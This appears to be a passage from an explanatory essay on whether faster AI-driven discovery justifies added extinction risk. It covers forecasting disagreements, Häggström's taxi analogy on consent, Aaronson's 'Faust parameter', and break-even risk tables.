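
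Clancy finds that science is still strongly worthwhile, even with more pandemics, if the risk of human extinction is left out. If it is included, the answer depends on how much people value the distant future and whose forecasts they believe. His forecasts come from a tournament in which specialists typically put the chance that an engineered pathogen wipes out humanity by 2100 at about 1 per cent. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, put it at about 0.01 per cent. This hundredfold disagreement is about biology, so more economic analysis can't settle it. Spread evenly over the rest of the century, the specialists' figure means about 1.1 million expected deaths a year among 8.2 billion people, and the superforecasters' about 11,000.

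### Asking the passengers

Even if a risk is worth taking on average, a company may have no right to take it for everyone. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines that you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver asks whether to try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

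You would refuse to take a 1 per cent risk of death to save five minutes, because if each person has 40 years left, that risk takes nearly five months of life from each of them on average. Saving five minutes would justify a risk of only about 1 in 4 million.

Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman deciding whether to release a new model. A model's benefits are far greater than saving five minutes, but far more lives are at stake, and nobody knows how likely they are to be lost. The driver asks the passengers first, while Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking.

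A company might defend building a risky AI system by saying that its rivals will take the same risk anyway. That would be a poor excuse for a taxi driver who wants to jump a canal with passengers aboard, since passengers who refuse can stay behind while another driver jumps. The excuse is stronger for an AI company because its rivals' systems could endanger everyone, so its own restraint may not keep people safe. But a public that rejects the risk rejects it for all the companies, and failing to stop some of them doesn't give any of them permission.

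Asking each person for consent wouldn't work. Häggström notes that giving everyone a veto would block any project that affects many people, but that without a veto it would be misleading to call their consent informed consent. He thinks companies need democratic consent instead, from well-informed voters in elections where the risk from AI is a central issue. Even then, the answer might depend on who was asked. A passenger on the way to hospital with a failing heart could reasonably accept more danger to save five minutes than a healthy child would, and people with incurable diseases may likewise accept more danger from AI.

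People also differ in how much risk they would accept on humanity's behalf. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this limit a Faust parameter and puts his own at 2 per cent, partly because AI might save us from other threats. Häggström won't name his own figure but considers present risks far above it. He warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because a 2 per cent risk per release would make human extinction more likely than not after 35 releases.

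### Working out the break-even

With about 60 million deaths a year, a discovery system that arrived three months earlier and prevented 1 per cent of the deaths in that time would save 150,000 lives. That is an ambitious assumption, since malaria causes only about 1 per cent of all deaths. With 8.2 billion people alive, an added extinction risk of about 1 in 55,000 would cancel the gain:

*break-even risk = (deaths per year × years gained × share prevented) ÷ number of people*

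The last two columns of the table also count future people. Häggström cites a conservative estimate by Bostrom that 10,000 trillion people could still live on this planet.

| Time gained | Share of deaths prevented | Lives saved | Break-even, present people only | Each future person counts for a millionth | Future people count in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1% | 4,900 | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 3.7 million | 1 in 2 trillion |
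| 3 months | 1% | 150,000 | 1 in 55,000 | 1 in 121,000 | 1 in 67 billion |
| 3 months | 10% | 1.5 million | 1 in 5,500 | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 6.7 billion |
| 3 months | 100% | 15 million | 1 in 550 | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 670 million |
| 2 years | 1% | 1.2 million | 1 in 6,800 | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 8.3 billion |

The acceptable risk grows in proportion to how much sooner discoveries arrive and how much good they do, so a system that prevents ten times as many deaths justifies ten times as much risk. The weight given to future people can matter far more. If they count as much as people alive now, almost any added risk is too high. Häggström is wary of that result because philosophers still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous numbers. He also thinks the case for caution doesn't depend on future people, since the danger to people alive now is serious enough.

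These thresholds apply to a catastrophe that would not otherwise happen. Hastening one that would happen anyway does much less harm. If humanity were going to die out and the system brought that forward by three months, 8.2 billion people would each lose three months, or about 2 billion years of life in all. Saving 150,000 people who each have 40 years left would gain 6 million years. The expected gain and loss would be equal if the chance of hastening the end were about 1 in 340, instead of 1 in 55,000.

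Nobody can measure a risk as small as 1 in 55,000. Suppose a company's safety team calculates a risk of one in a billion, but there is a 1 per cent chance that its reasoning contains a serious mistake, in which case the true risk is 1 per cent. The overall risk is then about 1 in 10,000, nearly all of it from the possible mistake. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and judged that it almost certainly couldn't. A 1946 report reached the same conclusion but still called further work "highly desirable". The physicists were right, but the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb, tested in 1954, badly underestimated its yield.

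The gain from shaping belongs in the same sum, because a builder may change how dangerous the next systems are:

*net lives saved = lives saved by arriving earlier − people × added risk + people × risk removed by shaping*

Suppose rivals' systems would carry a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction, and this builder's safeguards would halve it if the rivals adopted them. Adoption would save 4.1 million lives on average, 27 times the 150,000 saved by arriving three months early. But a builder can seldom be sure that rivals will copy it. If there is a 10 per cent chance that they will, the safeguards would save an average of 410,000 lives. If going first also makes the rivals hurry and adds a 1 in 20,000 risk of extinction, the average loss would be 410,000 lives, leaving only the gain from arriving earlier. With the same added risk but a 5 per cent chance of being copied, building would cause an average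 net loss of 55,000 lives.

If the risks are the same but a rival is only three days behind, arriving earlier saves 4,900 lives, and a 5 per cent chance of being copied still leaves a net loss of about 200,000 lives. If the rival is two years behind, arriving earlier saves 1.2 million lives, which outweighs the danger from speeding up the others even if they copy nothing.
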